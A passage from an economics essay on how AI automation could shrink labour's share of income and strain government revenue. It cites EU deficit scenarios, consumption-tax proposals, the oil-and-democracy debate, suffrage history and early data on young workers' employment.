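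Government revenue falls as a share of income by the gap between the two tax rates multiplied by the fall in labour's share, which here is 15% of 20 points, or 3 points. Growth of about 14% would return revenue to its original amount. In the last row, workers earn the same as at the start and the government collects 31% more.

Revenue of 31.5 easily covers the old level of public services. But if voters expect services and pensions to grow with the economy, the government needs 36 and is 4.5 short.

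*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this choice matters in the European Union, where the average tax rate is 37.0% on labour and 19.6% on capital. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percentage points of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services such as health care and education. The deficit figures below are percentages of the economy's output.

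| | Public services grow with demand | Public services stay at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12% | 14% |
| Change in the deficit from slower growth in tax revenue | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Change in the deficit from public services | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |

Between these extremes, public services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Automating public services as fast as the private sector would raise the deficit by 0.92 points instead of 0.87, because the extra income would all go to lightly taxed capital and people would want more services as the economy grew.

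These are scenarios, and at the historical pace this much automation would take 25 to 50 years. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work, so heavy unemployment would make the deficit worse than in these scenarios.

The deficit in the table depends on the assumption that cash benefits such as pensions keep pace with output. If they rose only as fast as wages, spending on them would fall by about 1.5% of output, more than enough to cover the deficit. A government could therefore balance its budget by letting pensioners fall behind the rest of the economy, so solvency alone is weak evidence of whom a government serves.

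### When capital can move abroad

The fix in the tax example was to raise the tax on capital from 15% to 20%, which lifted capital tax revenue from 9 to 12. If the higher rate drove a quarter of capital income abroad, that revenue would drop back to 9, and the country might lose wages as well.

Governments have behaved as if they feared this. The average corporate tax rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019 and has changed little since, according to the tax news site RegFollower. Even with these lower rates, corporate taxes provided 17.8% of tax revenue on average across 131 jurisdictions in 2022, up from 15.9% a year earlier.

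Some countries gain when multinationals shift profits to them. Irish corporation tax receipts rose nearly fivefold between 2015 and 2025, to almost €33 billion, about a quarter of the state's tax revenue, according to The Irish Times' *State's total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). Bastani and colleagues note that profit shifting also inflates Ireland's measured output. Other governments cannot easily tax those profits, and Ireland's revenue now depends on where a few companies choose to report them.

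Foreign ownership of AI would make the problem worse. If foreign investors financed all the new machines in the European scenario, and governments taxed capital income where its owners live, the deficit would rise by 2.9% of output. If governments taxed it where the machines operate, the deficit would rise by 0.8%, or by 0.2% with public services held at today's level. European governments therefore have a strong reason to tax AI where firms use it. But a Spanish firm may use an American company's model on a server in Ireland, and all three countries could claim the right to tax the profit.

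More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals' profits, which limits how far countries can undercut one another's tax rates. In January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from much of it, and most leading AI companies are American.

Profits are also a less steady source of revenue than wages. In 2024, corporate tax revenue fell by 1.1% of GDP in South Korea and 2.2% in Norway, and total tax revenue also fell in both countries, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*. A government that replaced taxes on wages with taxes on profits would need larger reserves for bad years.

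### Taxing what people spend

Higher wage taxes can't solve the problem once labour's share is small. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages can raise as a share of output:

*ℓ*/(1 + *εℓ*),

where *ℓ* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 33% when it is 40%, and under 10% when it is 10%. American taxes come to about 25% of GDP, and taxes on wages alone could no longer raise that much once the labour share fell below roughly 29%. Politics would set a limit much earlier, because reaching the 33% maximum would require taxing wages at 83%.

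Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden to consumption. Suppose someone has $100 in wages and $100 in savings, and spends it all. With a consumption tax of 25%, the $200 buys goods worth $160. A 20% tax on both the wages and the savings would also leave $160 to spend. A consumption tax therefore taxes existing wealth, which a wage tax does not. It also doesn't discourage investment, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Raising all current American revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5%.

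By the same reasoning, they would tax AI services that households buy and exempt those that businesses use in production. A tax on chips or robots would discourage investment, so they would mostly save it for a later stage, when AI systems own most of the capital and little of their output reaches human consumers. In their simplest model of that stage, the recommended tax on AI capital is about 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future. Under another set of assumptions, it is 11%. They would also tax rents, meaning returns above what is needed to attract an investment, such as monopoly profits or income from unimproved land. This wouldn't reduce investment, but officials would have to distinguish rents from a normal reward for taking risks.

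Consumption taxes have a further advantage when capital is mobile, because moving a data centre abroad doesn't change where its customers shop. But a foreign owner who receives the profits will spend them elsewhere, which is one reason the European deficit grows when foreigners own the machines. A rich resident who reinvests nearly everything would also pay little consumption tax for decades.

Governments have made changes this large before. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) lists modern income taxes in the early 20th century and value added taxes in its second half among the responses to major economic shifts, and adds that some of these responses came late. So the revenue problem looks solvable, at least while most of the gains pass through people or companies that governments can tax.

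A government still has to decide who gets the revenue. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a tax on capital reduces inequality in the short run if the government pays out the proceeds as a basic income. The tax reduces inequality less if the proceeds subsidise wages, and increases inequality if they subsidise AI.

### What oil did to democracy

Oil states offer a partial test of whether governments stay accountable when they don't need to tax their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He found some evidence for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and their people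 are less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs where workers tend to organise.

All three could apply to AI. The third best fits the argument about labour, because it concerns what people do for a living rather than what the ruler can afford.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached a different result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil, gas or minerals. They found no such tendency, and some of their estimates suggest that resources helped democracy.

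The two studies can reach different conclusions because they make different comparisons. Suppose a kingdom was a dictatorship before it struck oil and remained one afterwards. Comparing it with democracies that have no oil suggests that oil hinders democracy, while comparing it with its own past shows no effect. But the second comparison would miss oil's effect if the kingdom would have become a democracy without it. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by comparing oil producers with neighbours that had few resources, though a neighbour is only a rough guide to what would have happened without oil.

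Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect depends on the period. Foreign companies kept much of the oil profit until producing countries took over their oil industries in the 1970s. After that, according to their analysis, oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. If they are right, the danger comes from money that reaches rulers directly. AI profits mostly go to private companies, so a government has to tax those profits or own part of the companies to get a share. Public ownership is a common proposal for sharing the gains from AI, but where checks on rulers are weak, it could recreate the conditions of an oil state.

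Norway's success with its oil money probably owes much to the elections, courts and professional civil service it had before it found oil in 1969. But democracy doesn't guarantee that outcome. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil producer, and stayed one for about forty years before elected leaders dismantled the checks on their power. Its history suggests that oil doesn't rule out democracy, but that established elections aren't enough to protect it.

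Most of this evidence concerns whether dictatorships become democratic. There are too few cases like Norway to settle whether governments in rich democracies will stop answering to voters. Oil states also need soldiers, police and officials, whom AI might partly replace.

### Why elites extended the vote

If rulers shared power because they needed workers, workers could lose that power when rulers no longer need them. The history of voting rights only partly supports this argument.

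In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that elites gave up power by extending the vote in order to prevent revolution. Promising to help the poor was not enough, because elites could break the promise once the danger passed. Suppose redistribution would give workers 20 a year, and a revolution would be worth 10 a year to them after its costs. If elites pay only when revolution threatens, and it threatens one year in five, workers average 4 a year and would do better to revolt. With the vote, they secure 20 every year. If revolution threatened three years in five, workers would average 12 without the vote, so elites could keep power by paying them.

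In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested whether fear of revolution led European governments to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938. Governments were more likely to do so after revolutionary events in other countries, which their own policies could hardly have caused. This is good evidence that fear mattered. The threat came from workers' numbers and organisation as much as from the economic value of their labour, so a fall in that value alone wouldn't remove it, though automated policing might.

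Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer another explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). When few people could vote, politicians won elections by handing out favours. Favours became too expensive as the electorate grew, so politicians offered services that benefited everyone, such as clean water and sewers. Much of the elite gained from this, especially in crowded British cities where disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. After automation, owners of machines would still want protection from epidemics, though they might care less about good schools for other people's children.

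Women's suffrage fits the theory of revolution less well. Adam Przeworski, in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), finds that unrest helps explain why poorer men got the vote, while parties' hopes of winning elections better explain why women did. Competition between parties doesn't depend on what a voter earns.

These theories explain how people gained the vote, but taking it away is different. An elite that could safely refuse to share power in 1850 might still face courts, rival parties and millions of existing voters if it tried to take power back. But Acemoglu and Robinson's point about promises still applies. A basic income that a government can cancel next year is worth much less than one that voters can defend.

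### Whether labour is already losing ground

Workers' share of income began falling well before modern AI. It fell by about 5 percentage points of corporate income worldwide between 1975 and 2012, according to Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), cited by Bastani and colleagues. Labour can therefore lose ground slowly for decades while democracies survive, but data ending in 2012 can't show how AI is affecting the labour share now.

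Small recent changes in labour's share of income are hard to interpret, partly because economists have to decide how much of a shopkeeper's or farmer's income counts as wages. When Bastani and colleagues counted two-thirds of such income as labour's instead of none, Greece dropped from second to twenty-third in their ranking of how much automation would strain each country's budget. A one-point change in the labour share in a year may reflect the business cycle or a change in accounting.

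Tax records do not yet show a general decline in revenue from labour. Between 2011 and 2023, income tax on employees' pay grew relative to GDP in 18 of the 29 countries with data, according to the OECD, although it fell as a share of all personal income tax in two-thirds of them. But governments can collect more from labour by raising rates, so these figures are better evidence of solvency than of workers' bargaining power. They also end before companies began to use AI widely.

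The clearest warning is the relative decline in young workers' employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The study's first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used payroll records and put the relative decline at 13%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and the decline was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to replace people's work rather than assist it. The decline remained after they accounted for shocks that hit all of a company's staff, so a bad year for technology firms can't easily explain it.

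But the title of the 2026 study begins "No Widespread Displacement". A gap between two groups doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared, since some of the missing workers may have found jobs elsewhere. The group is also small. If it made up 1% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall would amount to about 0.2% of all jobs, too little to affect a government's revenue.

Other research finds smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than a couple of per cent. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, and Denmark's labour market differs from America's. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear disruption to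 the overall mix of American jobs by autumn 2025. Few executives in the international survey had seen any effect on employment either.

These results can all be true at once. A firm that stops hiring juniors leaves its existing staff's pay and hours unchanged, so a study of people who already have jobs would miss most of the damage. If firms are doing this, experienced workers could keep their bargaining power for years while fewer people arrive to replace them, and there would be little warning in the labour share or tax revenue.
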